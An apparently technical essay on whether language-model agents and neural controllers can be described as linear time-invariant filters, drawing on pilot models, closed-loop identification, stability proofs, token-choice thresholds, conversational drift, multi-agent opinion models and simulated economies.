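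1. Use 1, 3, 5, 9 and 17 cycles per 64 turns, with a start phase of zero. A sweep with an odd number of cycles visits all 64 points on the wave, and only their order changes. A model without memory would then have the same gain at every frequency.
2. Run each sweep twice in a row and analyse the second run, so that start-up effects have time to fade.
3. Divide the first harmonic of the output by that of the input, not by that of the exact answers.
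4. Repeat the same prompts in fresh contexts. Beyond random variation, any difference between the two sets of answers comes from the conversation.
5. Change the amplitude to test scaling, combine two waves to test additivity, and start the sweep later in the conversation to test time invariance.

The MathBode dataset already has some of the inputs needed for the last step. Cognitive Metrology Lab's *MathBode-LinearSystem* lists three input amplitudes, at 0.5, 1 and 2.5 times the standard size, and sweeps whose frequency changes continuously. But if each prompt is run in a fresh context, these inputs can reveal only the nonlinearity of a memoryless function.

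In a conversation, the model can read its own earlier answers, so its output becomes part of its input unless the experimenter removes those answers from the history. It may also recognise the sine wave and predict the next value, which would hide a lag that appears with less regular inputs. A sum of many sine waves with random phases, as Schoukens and colleagues recommend, would be harder to recognise.

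Existing agent benchmarks could provide a task for this experiment. *EconEvals* (2025) includes pricing problems in which an agent sets prices over many periods while the best price changes predictably. The agent can keep notes between periods. The benchmark scores how good the prices are, but varying the market sinusoidally at several frequencies and fitting a sinusoid to the agent's prices would give a gain and a lag at each frequency.

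A lag in such a test can come from the system being controlled rather than from the language model. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, had language models control a heater and a fan so that the temperature in a box followed a changing target for about six hours. With Mistral 7B in control, the temperature lagged the target by 15 to 20 minutes. Part of that delay comes from the box, which takes time to warm up and cool down, so the temperature could lag even under a controller with no memory. To isolate the model's contribution, the experimenter would need to compare the heater settings with the temperatures and targets the model received, at several frequencies.

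## Learned controllers in feedback loops

In a feedback loop, the controller and the machine respond to each other, so a record of the loop doesn't directly show what the controller contributes. Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they tried to describe human pilots as filters.

### The human pilot as a filter

*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) reviews three decades of such work. In the basic task, a display shows only the error, the difference between a moving target and the machine's output. The operator moves a stick to keep the error near zero. A practised operator's stick movements are close to a filtered and delayed copy of the error. The part the filter doesn't explain is called the remnant.

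The operator's filter depends on the machine being controlled. McRuer and Krendel made the rough fits in the table by sliding one recorded trace along another until they matched. The first row comes from a relatively untrained non-pilot and the other rows from a professional flying instructor.

| What the stick sets | What the operator's output follows | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The running total of past errors | 0.18 s |
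| Velocity | The error | 0.14 s |
| Velocity, in a machine that drifts away on its own | The error | 0.07 s |
| Acceleration | The error's rate of change | 0.43 s |

The combination of operator and machine varies much less. McRuer's crossover model describes it as

Y_p(ω) Y_c(ω) ≈ ω_c e^(−iωτ) / (iω)

where Y_p is the operator's frequency response, Y_c is the machine's, and τ is the delay. The crossover frequency ω_c is the frequency at which the product has a magnitude of 1. In terms of time, the machine's output moves at a speed of ω_c times the error from τ seconds ago. If the stick sets velocity, the operator only has to supply a gain. If it sets acceleration, the operator has to respond to how fast the error is changing, which takes longer.

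A filter measured on one machine therefore doesn't apply to another, but the crossover model predicts roughly what the new filter will be. If the stick is made twice as sensitive, for example, the model predicts that the operator will halve their gain, leaving ω_c unchanged.

In more careful measurements with a velocity stick, ω_c was 4.75 radians per second and τ was 0.18 seconds. The model's loop is stable if ω_c τ is below π/2, or 1.57, and here it is 0.86. For a target that contains frequencies up to 2.5 radians per second, a simple rule derived from the model gives an error variance of about 9% of the target's variance (⅓ × (2.5/4.75)²), and the remnant adds to that.

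The model fits tasks in which a trained operator gives full attention to one variable, the target moves unpredictably and the machine doesn't change. Steering a car to a heading and holding an aircraft's roll angle are approximate examples. The formula is accurate only near the crossover frequency, and MathWorks, whose simulation software includes the model, warns against using it for sudden steps. Operators can also learn to anticipate a repeating target. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011), "humans perform most linearly with random inputs", so part of the good fit comes from the choice of target.

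The remnant had a smooth spectrum. With a sum of sine waves as the target, regular sampling or a strong nonlinearity would have produced sharp lines. McRuer and Krendel conclude that the remnant comes mostly from random changes in the operator over time, perhaps in the delay. In that case the operator is time-invariant only on average, like Shulman's systems that are LTI in expectation.

### Fitting a filter inside a loop

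To measure the operator's filter, it seems natural to regress the operator's output on the error. Inside a loop, this can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose an agent receives x and produces an action a, while its environment responds to the action:

a = Kx + n, x = r − Ga

K is the agent's gain, n is its noise, G is the environment's gain and r is a signal from outside the loop. If r and n change slowly enough for the loop to settle, then

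x = (r − Gn) / (1 + GK)

a = (Kr + n) / (1 + GK)

The agent's input x contains the agent's own noise. If r and n are independent and have mean zero, with variances σ_r² and σ_n², regressing a on x gives

E[ax] / E[x²] = (Kσ_r² − Gσ_n²) / (σ_r² + G²σ_n²)

With no outside signal, the result is −1/G, which depends only on the environment. McRuer and Krendel warn of the same error in pilot measurements. To see how it arises, suppose a heater controller heats more when the room is cold, but its output also varies at random. Extra heat warms the room, so the data include strong heating at warm temperatures, and someone fitting a regression could conclude that the controller heats more in response to warmth.

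The table uses K = 0.5, G = 1 and a noise variance of 1.

| Variance of r | Gain from regressing a on x | Gain from using r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | Undefined |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The last column shows the remedy. The experimenter adds a test signal r that is independent of the agent's noise and divides the covariance of a and r by the covariance of x and r. The noise drops out of both covariances, so their ratio is K. For a system with memory, Enqvist gives the corresponding ratio at each frequency in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*. However, the test signal disrupts the loop's performance, as Sobolic and co-authors note.

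More data does not remove the bias. In an exercise from Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), a standard frequency-response estimate uses 10,000 measurements from a feedback loop. It shows a peak near 1 radian per second that the real system doesn't have, yet the estimated uncertainty at that peak is low.

Directly regressing a on x gives K, even without a test signal, if the environment responds only on the next step and the agent's noise is independent from step to step. This works because the present input then contains old noise but none of the present noise. More generally, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström show that methods based on predicting the next output can give correct estimates under feedback. According to Enqvist, the data must vary enough and the model must be able to describe both the system and its noise. If an agent's random choices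 influence it for many steps, the noise model would need to include this persistence.

### Policies made of linear pieces

A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, a program improves the policy by trial and error, using a numerical reward. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained neural-network policies to balance a pendulum on a motor-driven cart. Each network takes four inputs, the cart's position and velocity and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and outputs the motor voltage. Between input and output are layers of 36 and 10 units, and each unit applies max(0, x) (ReLU).

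For any input, each unit is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so the voltage is

V = k · z + c

where z is the list of inputs, k is a list of four gains and c is an offset. When the input moves far enough to switch a unit, k and c change, but V doesn't jump. Such a function is piecewise affine. Within one region, and with the offset subtracted, the policy is a constant gain with no memory, which is the simplest kind of LTI filter.

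A policy with one input shows how this filter fails at a boundary:

u = −2x − 3 max(0, x − 0.1)

The policy's gain is −2 up to x = 0.1 and −5 beyond it. An experimenter who tested only small inputs would predict −0.4 at x = 0.2, but the policy outputs −0.7. In a feedback loop, the machine's motion can carry the input many times across boundaries where the gain changes, so even a linear machine becomes part of a switching system.

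### Training on a linear model of the pendulum

Xu and Tran compared two policies with the same architecture, one trained on a linear time-invariant model of the pendulum that left out friction and some rotational inertia, and the other on a fuller nonlinear model. The comparison therefore tests a linear model of the machine, not of the policy. Each training attempt ended if the cart moved more than 0.2 metres from the centre or the pendulum tilted more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

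Both policies balanced the pendulum in simulation. When Xu and Tran ran the first policy on the fuller model, the motion looked much the same as on the linear model, except that the cart moved slightly past the 0.2-metre limit.

The difference was much larger in the laboratory. The policy trained on the linear model was run five times. The pendulum fell after 5 seconds in one run, and the cart ran off the track in two others, after about 4 and almost 30 seconds. In the remaining two, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The policy trained on the fuller model balanced the pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees, which is beyond the angle that ended an attempt in training.

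Xu and Tran also simulated each loop from 80,979 starting states. The policy trained on the linear model succeeded from 33% of them on that model but only 20% on the fuller one. The other policy succeeded from 57% on the fuller model. Xu and Tran chose many of the starting states near ones that had already worked, so these figures are useful for comparing the loops but are not success rates for random starts.

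Missing friction is a likelier cause of the failures than linearity, which may have little effect. At 0.2 radians, replacing the sine of the angle with the angle itself changes the value by less than 1%. Xu and Tran's analysis also supports the friction explanation. Of 12 physical parameters, the cart's friction ranked fifth in its influence on the loop with the first policy and ninth with the second. Training a third policy on a linear model with friction would help separate the two explanations.

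The successful policy also seems to fail a scaling test. Reversing a disturbance should reverse a linear controller's response, but this policy recovered much faster from counterclockwise taps than from clockwise ones. The taps were done by hand, so their sizes may have differed, but Xu and Tran also attribute the asymmetry to the network's failure to learn that the pendulum behaves the same way on both sides.

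### Proving stability without predicting the path

An engineer can prove that a loop is stable for every network of a certain kind, instead of approximating a network by one filter. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) splits the controller, without approximation, into an LTI system and a set of activation functions, such as tanh or ReLU. The LTI system contains all the weights and any memory. It sends signals to the activation functions and receives their outputs.

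The proof uses only one fact about each activation function. Its slope lies between 0 and 1 and it passes through zero, so its output w lies between zero and its input v. In symbols,

w(v − w) ≥ 0

The remaining steps are as follows.

1. Combine the machine and the LTI part of the controller into one linear system, with the activation functions attached.
2. Describe uncertainty about the machine by a similar inequality, which limits how far its response can differ from the model.
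3. Search for a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables that is positive for every nonzero state and cannot grow while the inequalities hold. A computer can do this efficiently.

If the search succeeds, the loop is stable for every activation function and every machine that satisfies the inequalities. If it fails, the loop may still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

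Junnarkar and colleagues alternate between a reinforcement-learning step and a correction that moves the controller to a nearby one that provably meets a required stability margin. They tested this in simulation on a cart carrying a flexible rod. The loop had to stay stable if its gain changed by about 3 decibels (40%) or its phase by 20 degrees. Networks without this requirement earned a reward of about 3,000 out of a possible 4,000. Guaranteeing the margins reduced the network's reward to 2,250, but its nonlinearity still gave it an advantage over an LTI controller with the same margins, which earned 1,500.

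The proof in this experiment applies to a simpler model with a rigid rod. It covers the flexible rod only if the difference between the two is within the margin, and the simulation alone doesn't show that it is.

A one-variable loop shows why such a proof is not a forecast:

x_(t+1) = 0.9x_t − φ(x_t)

For any φ where φ(x) always lies between 0 and x, the next state is between −0.1 and 0.9 times the current one, so the state's magnitude shrinks by at least 10% per step. Each loop in the table starts at x = 1.

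| Activation function φ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| ReLU | −0.100 | −0.090 | −0.081 |
| tanh | 0.138 | −0.013 | 0.001 |
| Guaranteed maximum size | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |

The guarantee holds in every row, but it doesn't determine even the sign of the next state. A filter fitted to one of these loops would give a definite prediction, which could be wrong.

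### Language models that reset the controller

A language model is usually too slow to run a fast control loop itself. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey from September 2026, Du and Chan (2026) recommend using it as a supervisor. An ordinary controller acts every few milliseconds, and every few seconds or minutes the language model chooses new parameters for it. The controller's output is

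u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(t_k))

where x is the machine's state, κ is the control rule and θ(t_k) is the set of parameters from the latest reset. The controller keeps these values until the next reset.

Whether the filter model still applies depends on what θ contains. If the language model changes only the target temperature of a linear heating system, the system's impulse response stays the same and the target is another input. If it changes the controller's gains, the loop's impulse response changes at each reset, making the loop a switched, time-varying system. A filter can then predict the temperature between resets, but not across them.

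Switching can make a loop unstable even if every setting is stable on its own. Suppose one setting turns the state (p, q) into (2q, 0), and another turns it into (0, 2p). Under either setting alone, any state reaches zero within two steps. But alternating between them, starting from (1, 0) with the second setting, gives (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and the state keeps growing. Holding each setting for at least two steps would prevent this. A slow supervisor can therefore help stability, although it also makes each decision using older data.

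Du and Chan treat a language model's mistake as an error δ in the parameters θ. They argue that if δ is usually small and the control rule changes smoothly with θ, the mistake acts like a limited disturbance that a robust loop can absorb. They call this argument "a design template, not a theorem".

The template needs particular care when θ is a gain. Consider a machine and controller that together follow

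x_(t+1) = 1.2x_t − θx_t

With an ideal gain of 0.5, the state shrinks by 30% per step. If the language model sets the gain to 0.1 instead, the state grows by 10% per step. The error of 0.4 in θ changes the controller's output by 0.4 times the state, so the disturbance grows with the state.

A check between the language model and the controller can prevent this. If the check accepts only gains between 0.3 and 2.1, the state in this example shrinks by at least 10% per step, whatever sequence of gains the language model outputs. Predicting the state's actual path would also require predicting those gains, and Du and Chan point out that a language model can respond differently to identical prompts.

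## Language-model agents over many turns

A language model generates text in a feedback loop. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how the model computes probabilities for the next token, a decoder selects a token, and the software appends it to the context before the cycle repeats. Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, treat this as a nonlinear autoregression, a sequence in which each value depends on earlier ones. A value can depend on as many earlier values as fit in the context window, which may hold about a million tokens.

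A linear time-invariant filter can have feedback. The earlier example with A = 0.5 reuses its own output: y_t = 0.5y_(t−1) + x_t. A language model differs because it must select one token at every step.

### Choosing a token is a threshold

In greedy decoding, the model picks the token with the highest logit. Suppose the top two logits are 5.0 and 4.9. A perturbation that lowers the first by 0.04 and raises the second by 0.04 does not change the choice. A perturbation twice as large reverses their order, and the model then continues from a different text. Doubling the perturbation therefore takes the visible response from none to a large one, whereas a linear system's response would only double.

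*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) states that if a perturbation changes each logit by at most ε, the model picks the same token whenever the top two logits differ by more than 2ε. Once one token differs, the perturbed and unperturbed runs have different inputs, so a small-perturbation analysis no longer applies.

Rounding errors can be enough to change which token a model picks. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) examines speculative decoding, in which a model checks several drafted tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. With exact arithmetic, this would never change greedy output, but only 94.0% of 2,700 outputs matched the ordinary ones over 100 tokens. The others diverged at 47 distinct points, where the median gap between the top two logits was 0, compared with 3.0 over all positions. Two thirds of these outputs later shared a run of eight tokens with the original,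 and the rest did not.

Splits can be much more common than that. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), rounding differences alone had changed 32% of greedy outputs by token 64 and 60% by token 128. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that with 16-bit BF16 numbers, over 90% of a reasoning model's answers to maths problems differed between computing set-ups, but only 2.2% did with 32-bit numbers.

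Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested the threshold with perturbations. Five agents discussed three health-financing plans for 20 rounds. While the model was generating one chosen token, the researchers added a vector to the residual stream near the end of the network, then checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials where the top two logits were close, and in none of the 2,560 trials where they were far apart.

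At the close positions, the text changed in about 4% of trials when the added vector was at most a tenth as long as the activation, 20% when it was three tenths as long, and 52% when it was equally long. Vectors that should narrow the gap, according to its gradient, changed the text in 43% of trials, and vectors in the opposite direction changed it in 2.5%. A linear calculation therefore helped predict which vectors would change a token. But the text did not respond as a linear filter would, because a linear filter's responses to opposite inputs are equal in size.

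A changed token can alter the wording of a discussion without altering its outcome. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. The wording remained different in all 15, but the agents' stated preferences or decision changed in only four, and the final decision differed in three.

### How long a linear forecast can last

In a chaotic system, two runs that start very close together move apart exponentially while both stay within bounds. If the first difference is δ_0, the difference after t steps is about δ_0 e^(λt), where λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast whose error must stay below Δ then lasts for

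T = ln(Δ/δ_0) / λ

steps. Halving the initial error adds only 0.69/λ steps, however small the error already is.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for this behaviour in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They added a tiny random vector to a prompt's embeddings, let a 1.5-billion-parameter model generate greedily, and compared the output with nearby runs.

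In about 90% of the pairs that Jaca and colleagues compared, both runs first chose identical tokens, and the distance between their internal vectors could even shrink. When one token then differed, the distance jumped and levelled off instead of growing smoothly and exponentially. Exponential curves generally fitted poorly, so they also measured the number of tokens before the first difference.

The formula for T is therefore a poor guide to how long a linear forecast stays accurate. The forecast can be accurate until the first different token and then become useless. How soon that token comes depends on how often the top two logits are close.

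In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, about 1.1% of positions had a gap of 0.023 or less. If a perturbation shifted every gap by 0.023 and half of these shifts narrowed the gap, it would change roughly one token in 180. If small gaps are evenly spread, halving the perturbation would double the average number of tokens before a change to about 360. If the perturbation grew exponentially, halving its initial size would add only a fixed number of steps before a change. The estimate assumes that the perturbation neither grows nor fades as the text gets longer, and other models and texts will have different gaps.

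An experimenter who already has the unperturbed text can do better by using a linear model to predict how much each gap along that text will change. The forecast should fail at the first gap that closes. Predicting what comes after that point requires running the language model on the new text.

To test how attention carries a perturbation forward, Jaca and colleagues also let the model attend only to the last w tokens. With w = 1, the runs never diverged, because no information could pass between positions. With slightly larger windows, they diverged almost at once. With medium-sized windows, the runs chose identical tokens until the perturbed prompt had dropped out of the window, and after that they could not diverge. With large windows, the prompt stayed in view and the runs diverged after a delay. A limited window can thus erase a perturbation completely, but only if the perturbed prompt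 leaves the window before any token changes.

Whether to call this chaos is debatable. Jaca and colleagues point to the sensitivity to small changes, and to the internal vectors' recurring patterns and low effective dimension. But a model that decodes greedily with a finite context window has only finitely many contexts, so its output must eventually repeat, though perhaps only after far more text than any real run would produce. The evidence on diverging runs also comes from a single small model.

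Random sampling makes individual runs less predictable but can make averages smoother. If two tokens have equal logits, raising the first one's logit by 0.02 raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.505. The average over many runs can therefore change in proportion to a small perturbation, as in Shulman's systems that are LTI in expectation.

### Context drift as a first-order filter

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fitted what amounts to a filter to whole conversations. They asked models to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while later messages asked for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. At each of eight turns, they measured D_t, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's token probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move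 further apart.

They then fitted the change from one turn to the next:

D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b D_t + noise

They interpret a negative b as a restoring force, which pulls the divergence back towards an equilibrium of −a/b. Moving D_t to the other side gives

D_(t+1) = a + (1 + b) D_t + noise

This is a first-order filter with a constant input, and its impulse response is 1, (1 + b), (1 + b)² and so on. The coefficient 1 + b, which can be calculated from the published values of b, is the share of a disturbance that remains one turn later.

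| Model | Reminders of the task | b | Coefficient 1 + b | R² | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 0.04 | 0.494 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.626 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.049 | −0.05 | 0.494 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.007 | −0.01 | 0.278 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.432 | −0.43 | 0.723 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.444 | −1.44 | 0.538 | 17.6 |

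Four of the six coefficients are between −0.25 and 0.04, so the fitted filters have almost no memory. A process with no restoring force, such as one where every D_t is an independent random draw with variance σ², would give similar coefficients.

1. The covariance of D_(t+1) − D_t with D_t is −σ², because D_(t+1) is unrelated to D_t.
2. Dividing by the variance of D_t gives b = −1, so the coefficient 1 + b is 0.
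3. The change D_(t+1) − D_t has a variance of 2σ², and the fit explains σ² of it, so R² is 0.5.

A lower value tends to follow a high one because most values are lower. For GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, b is close to −1 and R² is 0.494, almost exactly what independent noise would produce.

The coefficient of −1.44 for Llama-3.1-8B makes the filter unstable, because a disturbance of 1 would become −1.44, then 2.09, then −3.01. When b is below −2, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, so a more negative b does not always mean a stronger pull towards equilibrium. Dongre and colleagues' bound on drift assumes a factor between 0 and 1, and GPT-4.1 without reminders is the only case in the table that meets this assumption.

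Eight turns give only seven changes between turns to fit, and all the rank correlations in the paper are values possible with seven data points. With seven points, the R² of 0.538 implies a standard error of about 1.0 for the unstable coefficient, so the coefficient's true value could easily be zero.

With reminders, the estimated equilibrium fell for two models but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B. In a separate test with simulated customers, reminders lowered that model's average divergence by 12%. A reminder stays in the context and the model processes it again on every later turn, so it is not a pulse.

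The data support the simpler finding that divergence did not keep growing over eight turns. To test for a restoring force, researchers would need to disturb some conversations once and compare their later divergence with that of undisturbed copies.

### Linear models of agents that influence each other

Researchers have also fitted linear models to groups of agents that exchange opinions. In the DeGroot model, each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours'. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds a pull towards each agent's initial opinion. Both have the state-space form, with the list of opinions as the state.

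In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) tested such models on runs they had not used for fitting. Networks of 30 agents discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control, and another model scored each post from opposed to supportive. Adding a constant pull on all agents towards the same opinion reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. A nonlinear version, in which agents gave more weight to similar opinions, improved the predictions by at most a few per cent.

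This is some of the better evidence for a linear model of agents over time, because the model was tested on new runs. But much of its success comes from predicting where opinions will settle. Models that ignored the neighbours gave the best predictions in several cases.

The memory in the fitted model may also come partly from how opinions were measured. Each agent's previous opinion had a weight of 0.60 to 0.70. If an agent did not post during a time step, Probine and colleagues carried its last score forward. An agent with no memory that posted in 40% of time steps would therefore appear to have a weight of 0.6 on its previous opinion. Probine and colleagues note that the size of this weight depends on their choice of time step.

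Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tried to predict each change of opinion. Three agents spent five rounds diagnosing a disease from its symptoms, and each saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's. Confidence in the correct answer could rise above every agent's starting value, which averaging cannot produce. Pokharel and Dantu therefore added a hidden "anchor" for each agent, a fixed belief that keeps pulling the agent's opinion toward it.

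| Model | R² on the runs used for fitting | R² on a new run of the same case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | −0.94 |

A negative R² means the model predicted worse than the average change would have. Simple averaging reached an R² of only 0.05 to 0.13 on new runs, so the anchor helped considerably for Llama. For gpt-oss-20b, the apparently good fit was misleading.

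Other results also depend on the language model and on how far ahead the forecast goes. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3 agents followed the classical models closely, while Mistral Large agents fitted them worst. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes fitting a linear model to rounds 0 to 7 of a discussion and running it forward to round 10. The forecasts were less accurate than the fits because errors accumulated. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) questions whether the agents have any state to model, since influence between them seemed to depend only on the current prompt.

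### Shocks to simulated economies

Simulated economies come closer to an impulse-response experiment, because researchers can make one change and track the response. *SimCity* (2025) describes raising the prices of 7 of 44 goods by 50% at the start of year 15 in one simulation and cutting them by 50% in another. Prices gradually returned to their previous levels over the following years. Comparing the two simulations would test whether reversing the change reverses the response, as it would in a linear system.

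Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, studied a simulated Nepalese town where 100 language-model agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. The software recorded every transaction, and each step represented one hour. At step 24, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents. After another 311 steps, or 13 days, the difference in wealth between these agents and the others was still 96.7% of the grant.

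Read as an impulse response, this looks like a system with an extremely long memory. But the memory is in the bank balances. A balance follows the rule

balance_t = balance_(t−1) + income_t − spending_t

which is a filter with A = 1 that keeps any deposit forever. If the grant changes nothing about how agents earn or spend, 100% of it remains, even if the agents forget everything between steps. The 96.7% therefore shows how little the agents responded. Those who received the grant spent only 200 rupees more than the others on average, and this difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

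Regmi and colleagues also removed the tools that agents used to write, search and reflect on memories, and detected no effect on economic outcomes. This fits the idea that the accounts carry the state. But they had only six matched pairs of runs, too few to rule out modest effects, and they did not repeat the cash grant with these tools removed. Replacing the language model, by contrast, changed every outcome they measured.

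Their other main result is that a twelvefold increase in tourist arrivals raised business revenue by a factor of 4.62. This compares separate runs with constant arrival rates, so it measures static gain, not the response to a pulse. A constant offset explains why revenue did not rise in proportion to arrivals.

| Tourists per hour | Tourist spending (rupees) | Business revenue (rupees) | Revenue minus tourist spending |
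|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87,639 | 289,370 | 201,731 |
| 6 | 1,133,633 | 1,337,007 | 203,374 |

The last column hardly changes, so tourists' own spending accounts for almost all the extra revenue. This spending was also nearly linear in the arrival rate. At 2 tourists per hour it was 370,576 rupees, and a straight line through the two lower rates predicts spending at the highest rate to within 1%. The linearity probably reflects the simulator more than the language models, because the tourists' money comes from an account outside the agents' economy. The agents' wages rose by only 3%, which is within the range of chance, and the agents changed about 0.3% of menu prices.

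The rank correlation between agents' initial and final wealth was 0.964 after 2 weeks, 0.832 after 12 and 0.752 after 26. If it had shrunk by the same factor every two weeks, as in a simple first-order filter, it would have been 0.80 after 12 weeks and 0.62 after 26. Extrapolating from the two-week figure in this way would have underestimated how strongly wealth ranks persisted, although the 26-week figure comes from a single run.

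Memory appeared to matter more in Liu, Cao and colleagues' *EconAI* (2026), another simulated economy. Removing historical memory made unemployment swing sharply. This system has a filter built into it by hand, which updates each agent's economic sentiment as

sentiment_t = λ sentiment_(t−1) + (1 − λ) new score_t

where the language model supplies the new score and λ is between 0.8 and 0.95. A change in sentiment therefore takes about 3 to 14 updates to fade by half. That part of the persistence comes from the designers' formula, whatever the language model does.

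Liu and colleagues also told every agent about the US national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. Unemployment jumped and then partly recovered, but through 2021 it stayed higher than in a run without the announcement. The researchers kept the announcement in every later prompt, so the input was a step, not a pulse. The experiment therefore cannot show how long the effect would have lasted if the agents had seen the news only once.

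### Two signals at once

A Kalman filter estimates a hidden quantity by combining an old estimate with a noisy new signal. In its simplest form, the new estimate is the old one plus K times the difference between the signal and the old estimate. If K is constant, this is an LTI filter.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, fitted a "behavioural" version to language models playing a household or the chief executive of a firm. Each model started with an expected growth rate of 3%. It then received one piece of news about its own income or firm and one about the national economy, each either +5% or −5%, and gave a new expectation. The experiment had 720 trials. The fitted equation includes a weight for each signal and a weight for their product. In a linear filter, the product's weight would be zero.

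The average answers allow a direct test of additivity. The discrepancy D is calculated the same way as for paired pulses, except that each pulse is replaced by a switch from bad to good news.

| Model and role | Both good | Only own news good | Only national news good | Both bad | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, household | 7.02 | 2.38 | 1.25 | −4.95 | −1.56 |
| GPT-4o, executive | 7.84 | 2.45 | 1.58 | −5.08 | −1.27 |
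| Gemini 1.5, household | 9.28 | 3.42 | 1.16 | −6.07 | −1.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3, household | 4.83 | 2.47 | 2.33 | −3.12 | −3.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3, executive | 8.00 | 3.02 | 2.18 | −2.53 | 0.27 |

The table omits Gemini as an executive because the averages the paper gives for it are identical to another model's and do not match Gemini's fitted weights. The standard errors of D are about 0.2 to 0.4, so additivity fails clearly in four of the five rows. A stronger reaction to bad news than to good does not by itself explain this, because D would still be zero if each signal had a larger effect when bad than when good and the two signals' effects added up.

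Wang and Liu interpret the negative product term as interference, in which two signals weaken each other when presented together. The averages suggest more specifically that, for GPT-4o as a household, the household's own news had a larger effect when the national news was bad. Changing the household's news from bad to good raised the average expectation by 7.33 points when the national news was bad and by 5.77 when it was good. The experiment never presented a signal alone, so it cannot show whether adding a second signal weakens the first.

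The experiment also provides little evidence about memory. A forecast over many turns would require the weight on the old expectation. But the old expectation was 3% in every trial, so the fit cannot distinguish that weight from a constant added to every answer. Wang and Liu erased the history between trials, so they tested one update at a time.

Training can bring a model closer to a filter. Wang and Liu fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples from a linear rule that weights the model's own news by 0.4 and national news by 0.2. In the household role, its average answers then equalled 3 + 0.4 × own news + 0.2 × national news in three of the four cases. In the fourth, with two pieces of bad news, the formula gives 0, but the model averaged −0.49.

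### Memory files, tools and context limits

An agent may react differently to the same event on turn 5 and turn 50, because its history and notes have changed. If the model and software stay the same, the agent is still time-invariant but nonlinear, like Mamba. But someone who predicts its behaviour from events alone, without access to the history and notes, would see the response depend on when the event happens. The system itself can become time-varying if a website it uses as a tool changes or the developer replaces the model during the task.

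Memory files make the timing of a response hard to predict. Suppose an agent reads on turn 3 that a customer is allergic to nuts and records this in a memory file. The note may have no effect until the customer orders food on turn 90. The delay depends on the later request, so no fixed impulse response can describe it. The effect comes from combining two inputs, much like a product term in a Volterra series. EconAI similarly stores summaries of events and retrieves those that resemble the current situation.

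Writing a note is also a threshold, because the agent either records a fact or does not. A recorded fact does not fade with time, so the system can lack fading memory. Context limits have the opposite effect, because old messages stop influencing the agent directly once the software drops them. If the software replaces them with a summary, some details disappear and others may last for the rest of the task.

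Even a memory designed as a linear formula can vary with time. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an external record of each agent's belief. Without forgetting, a new message moves the belief b by

(w/n)(e − b)

where e is the evidence in the message, w is its weight and n is the total weight of evidence so far, including the new message. If n starts at 2 and every message has a weight of 1, the first message has a gain of 1/3 and the tenth has a gain of 1/12. With forgetting, old evidence loses weight, so n and the gain can level off and the formula approaches an LTI filter.

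The language model between this record and the conversation also distorts the evidence. Llama shifted all the evidence downwards by a constant amount, which an experimenter could subtract. Claude amplified negative evidence more than positive evidence, which violates the scaling property of a linear filter.

A direct test of time invariance would need to apply the same event at several different times. The experiments on simulated economies did not vary the timing. Regmi and colleagues gave every cash grant at step 24, and both of SimCity's price shocks came at the start of year 15. Dongre and colleagues gave reminders at two turns, but in the same conversation, so the second arrived while the first was still in the context.

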